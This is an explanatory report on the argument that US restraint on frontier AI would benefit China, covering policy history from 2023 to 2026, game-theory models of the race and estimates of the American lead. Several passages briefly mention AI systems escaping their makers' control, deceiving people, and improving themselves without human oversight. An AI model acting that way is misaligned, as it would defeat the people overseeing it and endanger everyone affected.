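# The argument that AI restraint would only hand advantage to China

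## What the argument says and how it has been used in US policy since 2023

Opponents of limits on artificial intelligence (AI) in the United States often argue that China would not accept the same limits, so American restraint would make the country lose its lead without making anyone safer. Since 2023, politicians, executives and commentators have raised this objection to a six-month pause in training, state safety laws and a voluntary testing programme. *Regulate or Compete?*, a 2023 newsletter post from Navigating AI Risks, collects earlier examples of the same reasoning. Mark Zuckerberg told Congress in a hearing on data privacy that American companies needed room to innovate in areas like facial recognition or they would fall behind Chinese competitors. A trade association whose members include Google and Apple warned in 2021 that antitrust bills would undermine American leadership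 in technology. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, said that China was "not busy stopping things because of regulation".

The present dispute is about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train them with enormous amounts of computing power, or compute, most of it in specialised chips. American companies design the best of these chips, and since October 2022 the US government has used export controls to restrict the sale of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Training produces the model weights, a very long list of numbers, and anyone who has a copy can run the model. Some developers, many of them Chinese, release open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. The lead is how far the best American models are ahead of the best Chinese ones, and analysts usually give it in months.

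Restraint can mean any deliberate limit on how fast or how freely companies develop frontier AI. A pause stops companies from training more capable models for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing slows the growth of capabilities without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Either is unilateral if the United States or its companies adopt it without a matching Chinese commitment, and conditional if it lasts only while China does something specified or while the US lead stays above a set size. The measures in dispute vary widely in strictness. A law requiring developers to test their frontier models and report the results is among the mildest. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a stricter measure, a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model is used to help build the next one. A one-year halt to frontier training by the United States alone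 would be stricter still.

### The argument at its strongest

Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, stated an early version of the argument clearly at a Senate Armed Services Committee hearing in April 2023. He said that AI would be the determining factor in all future competition between great powers, and that the greater risk lay in "taking a pause while our near-peer competitors leap ahead of us". The witnesses made much of the rest of the case, and the transcript, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), remains one of the best sources for the argument in its proponents' own words.

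If AI determines which country has the stronger military, the better cyberweapons and the more productive economy, then being second is dangerous even for a country whose models are safe. China aims to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. An agreement to stop AI development would be hard to police. Jason Matheny, head of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US government, told senators that brokering a verifiable international pause would be close to impossible. AI also lacks the signatures that intelligence agencies usually rely on to tell a benign project from a malicious one.

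If the United States stopped anyway, the world would still face the dangers that worry advocates of restraint once Chinese developers reached the same level. An engineered pathogen or a system that escapes its makers' control would be dangerous whatever the nationality of the laboratory, and Rounds thought that America's rivals had shown considerably less concern about the ethics of the technology. The United States would also have given up its lead to China, along with some of the capabilities it would need to defend itself. The argument's strength is that someone who takes the risks of AI entirely seriously could accept every step of it and oppose unilateral restraint.

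Proponents also argue that if Chinese models became the world's standard, the values China imposes on them would spread too. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the defence software company Palantir, told the same hearing that China requires its generative models to display socialist characteristics and forbids them to help overthrow the state. A more recent version of the argument concerns market share. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, holds that a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by owning the open-weight model on which everyone else builds. Leavy considers China already ahead on the second count, citing three billion downloads in six months of Qwen, a Chinese open-weight model.

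The argument is enough on its own to oppose a pause, but it needs an extra step to oppose a light measure, because a few weeks of testing would not obviously give China an advantage. David Sacks, an investor who was the White House's AI adviser until March 2026 and has kept much of his influence since, reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review could become a licensing regime in practice, slow American development and so give China the lead. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026), in *AI Governance by Phone Call*, supported the review that Sacks opposed, but they grant that a 90-day window is a real disadvantage in a fast race and that delays may compound. They also doubt that the government has the staff to test every model in the queue, since developers had recently released six in three months. The extra step is a forecast about American politics and bureaucracy, and it could be wrong even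 if China behaves exactly as the argument expects.

### The pause letter and the California bill, 2023–2024

On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter calling on all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Rounds was responding to this letter when he asked the witnesses whether anyone could expect competitors to pause as well, and what would happen if only the United States slowed down.

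The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause that was "public and verifiable" and included "all key actors", with governments imposing a moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. Rounds and the witnesses could fairly object that such a pause was unobtainable, as Matheny did. But much of the discussion concerned a halt by the United States alone, which the letter had not proposed. Sankar asked what would be different after five months and 29 days, apart from the advantage ceded to the adversary. Josh Lospinoso, who ran the security company Shift5, expected adversaries to carry on and the United States to lose its leadership on ethics and norms.

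No leading laboratory paused. But the witnesses had used the China argument only against the pause. Earlier in the same session, Matheny had called for licensing large models and the compute behind them, and for mandatory reports on large training runs. Sankar had said he would welcome a regulatory approach. Matheny also thought guardrails would help democracies keep the lead, because allies were looking to Washington for guidance. He considered the strongest argument for a pause to be that American laboratories needed time to secure their models against theft. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report their largest training runs to the government, much as Matheny had recommended. Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

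In 2024 the dispute moved to California, over SB 1047, a bill by the Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. The bill would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write and follow safety plans and remain able to shut the models down, and the state's attorney general could have sued them over catastrophic harm. OpenAI opposed the bill in an August 2024 letter, arguing that it would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California, and that federal rules were the way to protect America's edge in AI. Nancy Pelosi, a Democrat and former Speaker of the House, also opposed it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds frontier models, supported it.

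California's legislature passed SB 1047, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. The veto is weak evidence of the China argument's power, since Newsom's main stated objection was that the bill selected models by size and cost and ignored how risky their uses were. State legislation also continued after the veto. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) notes that both California and New York had passed laws on frontier models by mid-2026.

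### The race as federal policy, 2025

Under the second Trump administration, the argument became part of the government's position. Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris in February 2025 that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and warned other governments against technology partnerships with authoritarian regimes. His speech came two weeks after the Chinese company DeepSeek had caused a sharp fall in American technology shares. The United States then declined to sign the summit's declaration. In an interview with the *New York Times* that May, Vance raised much the same objection to a pause as Rounds had, saying that if America paused and China did not, Americans might end up subject to AI under Chinese control.

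The administration's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, described a race for global dominance. It told agencies to remove rules that hold AI back and to consider a state's AI laws when awarding certain federal funds. It also called for stricter enforcement of export controls and for the government to evaluate frontier models for national security risks, so even this plan did not treat every check on developers as helping China.

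Congress was harder to persuade. Supporters of a ten-year ban on state AI regulation had attached it to that summer's budget bill, and one of their main arguments was that companies needed freedom from oversight to grow fast enough to beat China. The Senate removed the ban by 99 votes to 1. A second attempt, through the annual defence bill, failed in December. Trump then issued an executive order on a national AI policy framework, and the Justice Department later joined a lawsuit by xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. In June 2026 a bipartisan group in Congress circulated a draft that would temporarily override some state laws but also create a federal framework in their place.

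### The executive order of May and June 2026

The argument had its most direct effect on an almost entirely voluntary measure. In spring 2026 Anthropic developed Mythos, a model so good at finding security flaws in software that the company limited its release. The White House responded with a draft executive order under which developers could choose to give national security agencies access to their most advanced models up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI indicated their support. The signing ceremony was scheduled for 21 May, but the White House called it off about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

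Trump told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he did not want to get in the way of that lead. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg had all spoken to him in the preceding hours. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes a last-minute campaign by the three and reports that Sacks had earlier indicated he would not oppose the voluntary framework. How much China weighed in the decision is uncertain. A source quoted in Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) said the main reason was that Trump "just hates regulation". If so, he would have cancelled the order whatever the size of the US lead, and the China argument would be the public justification for a decision he made for other reasons.

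Twelve days later Trump signed a revised version. According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), Sacks had secured a 30-day window and kept the framework voluntary despite pressure to make it mandatory. Sacks had also pushed for a clause ruling out mandatory licences for new models, but Frazier and Rozenshtein had already found that clause in the leaked May draft, so the shorter window was the main change. In BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vance now at a lobbying firm, called the result a minor win for the technology industry and judged the order otherwise much the same as earlier drafts.

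Under the final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), developers may give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", meaning selected organisations that receive it early so that they can strengthen their defences. Several accounts misdescribe this period as a month of testing before public release, which can come later still. Taking part is optional, and it delays a developer who would have given partners early access anyway by at most 30 days.

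### The slowdown call and the Shenzhen summit, autumn 2026

In September 2026 the industry itself proposed restraint. Amodei published an essay calling for companies to slow the growth of AI capabilities so that work on preventing harm could keep up, and the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind backed the call. Trump answered within days, writing in one post that whoever wins AI, wins. RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) reported that in other posts he dismissed the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world as a hoax, and ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) reported his claim that he was himself a sufficient guardrail. Calling the danger a hoax is a separate objection from the argument about China, which matters only if the danger is real. If the danger is a hoax, there is no reason to slow down even if China agrees to do the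 same.

The Washington Free Beacon's editorial *Hey Dario* (2026) argued that cooperating with Beijing on global pacing, as Amodei's plan proposed, would mean ceding the American edge. But if both countries slowed by the same amount, the lead in months need not shrink. The editors would have to show that China would cheat or that a slower race favours the country behind, and they showed neither. Leavy objected more specifically that the plan would weaken American open-weight developers in a market where China is already strong. Amodei wanted independent evaluators inside laboratories, tests before release and someone able to withdraw a faulty model, but nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once people have downloaded it.

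Sacks, whose warning about China had helped stop the May order, argued differently this time. In the post that the Free Beacon quoted, he told the companies to slow down on their own if they wanted to, but without an antitrust suspension that would let them form a cartel or a regulatory approval process that would shield them from product liability. He saw no disaster in OpenAI and Anthropic trading some raw power for reliability and called it good business. This is hard to reconcile with the view that any American slowdown helps China. Amodei's call was not tied to a bill, so the attacks on it did not defeat any particular measure. By early December, Congress had passed no law on pacing.

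On 19 November Trump told leaders of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum in Shenzhen, China, that AI was almost completely good but had some bad elements that needed careful management. He then said that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard, *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish state news agency Anadolu, instead has him opposing "globalist" regulation, which would mean he rejected international rules but left open the question of domestic regulation. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) also presents the speech as a rejection of international rules. No specific measure was under discussion,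 and the leaders announced no safety mechanism.

A few days earlier, the Commerce Department had tightened the export controls so that data centre operators in Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil would need an American licence to get advanced chips. This was meant to stop Chinese companies from renting abroad the compute they may not buy at home. Opposing restraint on American developers and supporting it for Chinese ones both follow from wanting to protect the American lead. Matheny took both positions in 2023, when he rejected a pause and praised the controls.

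### Who accepts the argument

The dispute cuts across party lines and views of the threat from China. Days before the cancelled signing in May 2026, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump loyalists urged the president to require testing of powerful models before release, which went further than the order he then refused to sign. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent reportedly wanted the order signed. In a poll of Republican voters that the Future of Life Institute published that week, 79% favoured government safety tests before release and 87% favoured letting the government block models that threaten national security. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figures should be treated with some caution, but the 99 to 1 vote in the Senate is consistent with them.

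In *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild*, published by the Heritage Foundation, an influential conservative think tank, Dorsey (2025) directly attacks the idea that competition with China calls for deregulation. Dorsey measures victory by how widely people use AI. Beijing can order its citizens to adopt it, but Americans have to want it, and only 39% of them see AI products as more beneficial than harmful, against 83% in China. Since most people tell pollsters that they would trust AI more if laws governed it, Dorsey concludes that safeguards would speed adoption. However, polls about trust are a poor guide to what people will buy. Dorsey is also writing about consumer protection and state laws, and a country could lead in everyday use of AI while falling behind at the frontier. *Trump's AI Order Won't Stymie U.S. Competition with China* (Sheehan 2026), written for the Carnegie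 Endowment for International Peace, is more relevant to the frontier. It points out that China imposed far heavier testing duties on its own developers than either version of Trump's order contained, and largely caught up during the same years.

Many advocates of restraint accept the argument's main premise, that it matters who leads in AI. Amodei has long supported export controls on the ground that an authoritarian government with the most powerful AI would be a danger to the world. The Navigating AI Risks post treats American leadership as worth keeping, but recommends guardrails even if they slow innovation somewhat. Its reason was that in 2023 the American lead seemed large enough to allow for them, with Chinese firms well behind and the export controls only beginning to take effect.

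## The claims the argument depends on

To use the China argument against a particular measure, an opponent has to show five things:

1. The measure slows the development of frontier models in the United States.
2. The delay is large enough to matter against the American lead.
3. China does not slow down as well, whether by choice or because its developers advance by following the American frontier.
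4. The lead that America loses gives China real power.
5. The harm from that power outweighs the safety gained.

The argument fails against a measure if any one of these five claims is false. A law that delays American developers by a week barely reduces their lead, however hostile China's intentions. A year-long halt would slow them, but China might still gain little ground. If its companies are fast followers, which stay close behind by copying and adapting what the leader has shown to work, they would soon have less to copy.

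People who say that restraint would *only* help China skip the weighing in the last claim, because "only" means that restraint adds no safety. If that were true, restraint wouldn't be worth losing even a day of the lead. They usually argue that Chinese developers would reach the same dangerous capabilities anyway. But American laboratories are ahead and will probably build the first dangerous systems, so if they take more care, an accident is less likely in the meantime, whatever happens in China later.

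How much a delay improves safety also depends on the state of the technology. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that slowing down made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time could not act coherently in the world or deceive people effectively, so studying them would have taught researchers little about dangerous systems. He thinks today's models provide much more evidence about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. On this account, Sankar's question about what a six-month pause would change has a better answer now than it did in 2023.

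### Three measures of different strictness

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are testing and reporting laws. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* summarises what such laws require of the largest developers. They must publish a safety policy and a document setting out what their models may and may not do. They must test whether a model could help someone attack critical infrastructure or make biological weapons, and tell the government if it could. They may not punish employees who report breaches. None of these rules requires a company to stop training. SB 53 also requires developers to report how they protect unreleased model weights, which might even help the American lead by making the weights harder to steal.

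Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors without human intervention or understanding. A qualified agency could lengthen it substantially, according to the text quoted in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). During the wait, a company would continue its research with the best model it already uses, which is only slightly worse, as Gould and Bostock (2026) point out in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. Forecasts of the resulting delay range from about two to five months, depending on the milestone, well short of the year or two that Amodei hopes for.

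The strictest example is a one-year halt to frontier training by the United States alone, while customers kept using existing models. Almost no prominent advocate of restraint proposes this, and Amodei rejects any pause, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It is still worth examining because opponents of milder measures often argue as if this halt were being proposed.

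Opponents who use the China argument have to show something different for each measure. It is hard to show that the testing law would cause a delay long enough to matter, so they add the forecast that light rules will grow into heavy ones. The waiting period slows development by design, so the dispute is about whether a few months is a lot compared with the lead over China. Nobody disputes that the year-long halt would be a large delay, but its opponents still have to show that China would keep going at full speed and that the lost lead would matter more than the safety gained.

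### Mutual and unilateral pauses

The argument in its usual form does not apply to a pause that China has joined, because China would be slowing down too. Yet opponents regularly answer a proposal for a mutual pause as if it were unilateral. Astral Codex Ten's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* satirises this exchange. A supporter suggests an agreement with China, then ways to verify it, then inspections of data centres on both sides. Each time, the opponent replies that China would race ahead while America paused.

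The satire resembles real debates. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms humans at nearly everything. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build superintelligence safely and the public strongly supported it. The American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, replied that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China", as Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) recount in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*. Critics of the 2023 pause letter had made the same argument.

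PauseAI, the largest activist group in the field, asks for an international pause under a treaty that China would have to sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a halt, wants enough major powers to declare that they are willing to stop, so that stopping puts no country at a disadvantage. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a coalition led by the United States and China. Their proposal centres on verification because the two governments do not trust each other.

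Lifland, writing for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is a partial exception. He wants the United States to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. The pause would therefore start unilaterally, but whether it continued would depend on China. The China argument applies to the opening months, and an opponent would have to estimate how much of its lead America would lose before it resumed.

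There are also good objections to a mutual pause, since China might refuse to sign, or sign and cheat. But these objections depend on China's intentions and on whether secret training can be detected, so showing that a one-sided pause would be unwise doesn't support them. Supporters of restraint can make the opposite mistake. A testing law or waiting period passed by Congress would bind American companies whatever China did, so saying "we want a treaty" doesn't answer someone who thinks such a law would give up too much.

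### Two games

Opponents of restraint often describe the contest as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by racing, whatever the other side does. The table lists each outcome's value to the United States first, then its value to China.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, America gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, America gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. China faces the same choice, so both race and end up with 1 each, although both could have had 3. A promise to hold back is worth little, because whoever makes it gains by breaking it. An agreement would need penalties heavy enough to make racing the worse choice.

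Now suppose that racing alone is worth 2 instead of 4.

| Assurance game | China restrains | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

America now does best by restraining itself if China does, and by racing if China races. Game theorists call this an assurance game, a stag hunt or a trust dilemma. Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both stable, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. With these numbers, restraint is the better choice for a government that thinks its rival is more likely than not to restrain itself. If the rival is certain to race, restraint is a mistake in both games. The assurance game therefore supports an agreement that both sides can verify, but not an unconditional halt by one side.

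A shared risk of losing control of AI can turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. If a race by either country exposes both to a risk of disaster equivalent to losing 2 points each, the payoff for racing alone falls from 4 to 2, for mutual racing from 1 to −1, and for restraining alone from 0 to −2, while mutual restraint stays at 3. The outcomes then rank as they do in the assurance game, so each country does best by matching the other's choice. Any expected loss above 1 point would have the same effect.

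Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) give a general rule for when the race is a prisoner's dilemma in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Let A be the value of building human-level AI first, B the value of coming second, x the chance that a country which holds back still beats a rival that races, and c the shared harm from the risk. The race is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c, and an assurance game if it is smaller. For example, if coming first is worth 10 points more than coming second, and a cautious country still has a 30% chance of winning, its rival gains 2 points by racing. A shared harm of more than 2 points would remove the rival's incentive to race against a cautious country.

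Even a small risk of disaster can turn the race into an assurance game if the disaster is bad enough. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the threshold at a 50% chance of disaster if disaster is as bad as winning is good, 10% if it is nine times as bad, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. How bad it would be to lose the race does not affect this threshold, but it does affect how much trust the two sides need. If restraining alone were worth −4 in the assurance game instead of 0, a government would have to be about 83% sure that its rival would also restrain itself before restraint became the better choice.

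Someone who sees little danger in AI may think that both countries racing is better than both holding back, since the benefits arrive sooner. Game theorists call a game with these preferences Deadlock, and it leaves the two sides nothing to negotiate. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) starts from payoffs of this kind: each player gets 2 points a round if both choose the unsafe option and 1 if both play safe. The unsafe option also carries a risk that builds up over the game. Once that risk passes about 13%, two players who always choose the unsafe option do worse than two who always play safe.

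The RAND model also builds in the assumption behind the word "only". Its shared cost is the same whether one country races or both do, so a country that restrains itself alone removes none of the risk. The report acknowledges that a different assumption would change the game. If two racing countries create twice the risk of one, the expected loss is 4 when both race. Mutual racing is then worth −3 and restraining alone −2. Restraint becomes the best choice whatever China does. Whether two racers are twice as dangerous as one is a hard empirical question, and assuming that unilateral restraint doesn't reduce the risk can't settle it.

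Realists, who hold that states must look after their own security because no higher authority will, tend to expect the prisoner's dilemma. They think states care about relative gains, meaning what a state gains compared with a rival. A government that cared about nothing else would subtract China's payoff from its own. It would then value mutual restraint and mutual racing at zero, racing alone as positive and restraining alone as negative. It would therefore race in either game, even if racing risked a disaster that would hurt both countries equally.

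Few realists go that far, because a state has to survive to enjoy any advantage. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2025) start from the realist premise that states put survival first, and imagine an American government that sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence. The government also sees a 20% chance that China will build one if it does not, and it considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It builds, because 10% is less than 20%. But if it were confident that China would hold back, the only risk left would be the 10% from building its own, and it would hold back too, so even a government that thinks this way is in an assurance game.

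The two governments may also disagree about which game they are in. Suppose Washington puts the expected loss from a race at 2 points and Beijing puts it at half a point. Beijing then values racing alone at 3.5 and mutual restraint at 3, so it races. Washington expects this and races too, although it would have preferred an agreement. Both also race if each puts the loss at 2 but believes the other is less worried. Astral Codex Ten suggests that the Chinese leadership mostly does not believe in superintelligence. That would make Beijing less afraid of a race, but also less eager to win one.

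Even governments that agree about the danger may choose differently because one of them is ahead. Roussel and colleagues find conditions under which the leader pauses, since it will probably win anyway, while the country behind races because it sees a chance to overtake. In their model, however, "pausing" means taking a slow and completely safe route to superintelligence, and a country that pauses can still win. The result is therefore better evidence for slower development by the leader than for a halt.

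### Whether a small lead is decisive

All these payoffs depend on what a lead in AI would let a country do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological lead large enough to allow complete world domination, according to an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank. *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024) by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, makes the best-known recent case that AI could give such an advantage. He expects superintelligence to give a military advantage perhaps comparable only to that of nuclear weapons, and he thinks every month of lead will matter for safety as well.

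For a lead of a few months to give lasting power, the leader would have to build a model with an ability its rival could not counter, put it to use in its armed forces or intelligence agencies, and then do something the rival could not undo by catching up a few months later. Katzke and Futerman set two demanding conditions. The leap in military capability must be very fast, because other states could match a gradual improvement or attack the project before it was finished. The AI must also defeat nuclear deterrence. A country whose missiles still work can threaten retaliation even if its models are six months out of date.

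The best reason to think a lead of a few months could be enough is that AI now helps build better AI. The country with the better model does faster research, which gives it a still better model. Even if the lead stayed at six months, progress that was five times faster would fit as much into those months as two and a half years did before. Some people in Silicon Valley believe that an AI past a certain threshold might need only weeks or hours to become superintelligent. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because of its growing ability to build the next generation of AI.

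Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper, adds that a government could deploy a new capability for autonomous targeting or finding software flaws in "weeks, not years". Its best evidence comes from computer security. After Anthropic gave selected partners early access to Mythos, Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese laboratory had reached this capability first, it could have given those flaws to its government to exploit. A short lead can therefore give a real advantage, but the advantage shrinks as defenders fix the flaws. The paper recommends a lead of 12 to 24 months, which suggests that Anthropic does not count on a few months being enough. It also rejects the idea of a finish line and accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster.

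Many people who study military power or China's economy think that adoption matters more than the model. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* reports estimates that Chinese open models are three to seven months behind, and calls such a gap effectively meaningless for the military because armed forces take years to absorb AI. This is an overstatement, because if both armies need two years, the one with the better model still gets it into service months earlier. But when adoption takes years, small differences in speed can cancel a lead. If one army needs 18 months to adopt a model and its rival needs 24, the faster army can get its model six months later and still put it into service at the same time.

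Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country with an AI lead would be leading in. An AI-driven drone needs minerals, factories, energy, supply lines and trained units as well as software, and one country could have the best model while another had the best robots. He adds that talk of an AI lead tends to leave out other sources of power, including alliances. According to Astral Codex Ten, China accepts having models one or two years behind the American ones and hopes to win by putting them into factories, drones and weapons systems sooner. This plan makes sense only if nobody reaches superintelligence in the meantime. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, from a newsletter on the geopolitics of AI, makes the stronger claim that a country could gain a decisive advantage through deployment and infrastructure even while frontier models converge.

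If AI spreads through armies and factories at the speed of earlier technologies, the months lost to a waiting period will not give China much power. If AI improves itself so quickly that months are decisive, they could give China much more power, but the safety risks are also much greater. Katzke and Futerman point out that very rapid progress leaves researchers little time to develop methods of control, and that a system able to overwhelm any army would threaten its own makers if it escaped. An opponent of restraint must therefore assume the same rate of progress when estimating both China's gain and the danger.

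Amodei takes the possibility of a decisive lead seriously but still wants to slow down. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarises his case in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. But Amodei argues that American companies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, since slowing more could let Chinese projects overtake them.

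## Measuring the American lead

If Amodei is right, the size of the lead determines which measures the United States can take without falling behind. In late 2026 people usually estimate it at about three months. That figure comes from benchmark scores, and other methods give anything from a few weeks to two years. Analysts also compare how much compute each country has, how good its models are in specialised fields such as cybersecurity, and how widely its economy and armed forces use AI.

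### Months between matching scores

The three-month estimate comes from *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka looked up the score of the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, on a progress index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis. The first closed model on public sale to reach that score was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, which came out 93 days before Raschka did the calculation on 3 December.

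The size of the American lead depends on the date chosen to measure it. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot began selling access to K3.1 Pro on 23 October, 52 days after the release of Fable 5.1. When Moonshot released the weights on 4 November, the lag was 64 days. The lag then grows by a day every day until a Chinese company releases a better model.

Comparing open-weight models with closed ones is also slightly different from comparing China with the United States, since some Chinese models are closed and some American ones are open. At present this makes little difference to Raschka's figure, because the best open-weight models are Chinese. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, is about six months behind the frontier.

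The research group Epoch AI combines benchmarks in another way. As the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, explains, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) assumes that each model has a single level of ability, C. Each benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which sets how sharply scores rise with ability:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

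A model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Epoch AI estimates all these numbers together, so nobody has to decide by hand how much each benchmark should count. Turning a gap in ECI points into months requires an estimate of how fast the frontier is rising:

months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

At 14 points a year, close to scaling01's estimate for OpenAI, a gap of 5 points is about 4.3 months. At 25 points a year, the estimate for Anthropic, the same gap is 2.4 months.

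Epoch AI's data show how the two methods compare. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 when it came out on 20 April 2026, five months after Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro, already on sale, had scored 157.7. That gap of 6.1 points converts to 5.2 months at 14 points a year, so at that point the two methods gave similar results. Three days after K2.6 came out, OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which scored 159.4. The gap in points now converted to 6.6 months, although K2.6 was still five months behind Gemini 3 Pro.

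These scores are also imprecise. The confidence interval for K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3, a range equal to more than nine months of progress at 14 points a year. Some of that error probably affects every model alike, so the gap is known more precisely than either score, but not to the nearest week.

The choice of index matters even more than the choice of day. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Mo Abu Baker's Shortform* (2026) noted that K3.1 Pro has an ECI of 162, a score GPT-5.5 Pro had passed on 23 April. That puts K3.1 Pro six months behind on the day it went on sale, compared with 52 days on the index Raschka uses. In July, scaling01 found a similar split for K3.1 Pro's predecessor, Kimi K3, which was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on Artificial Analysis' main index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI. Agent tasks and short coding problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index,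 which scaling01 considers a good guide to everyday usefulness but not to general ability.

News reports often give the gap as a percentage instead. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate that the gap fell from 9% in May to 6% in June. By October the figure was about 3%, according to China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). This percentage can shrink while the lead in months stays the same, because scores bunch together near the top of a test. With the formula above, a leader and its rival might score 73% and 50% on a benchmark, then 98% and 95% after both have improved by the same amount.

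All these figures measure how long ago American models were as good as Chinese ones are now. Someone considering a halt needs a forecast of how long Chinese developers would take to reach the present American level. In July scaling01 estimated that they would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview between about 8.6 and 11 months after its limited release on 7 April. That is roughly twice the backward-looking ECI gap for Kimi K3. K3.1 Pro's score of 162 doesn't show that it beat the forecast, even though scaling01 put Mythos Preview at 161, because Epoch AI revises its scores as results come in. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, rose from 159.4 in May to more than 162 by the autumn. K3.1 Pro was still slightly below GPT-5.5 Pro, which scaling01's figures place below Mythos Preview.

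### How the gap has moved since 2023

An Epoch AI comparison made after the release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025 found that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. The early open-weight models that approached the frontier were American. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, names Meta's Llama-2-70B, from 2023, as the first.

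The lag has sometimes changed greatly within weeks. DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, matched a closed model that was almost ten months old, according to *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a tracker that uses the Artificial Analysis index. Raschka puts DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, only 130 days behind. An estimate of China's lag based on V3 would have been much too high a month later.

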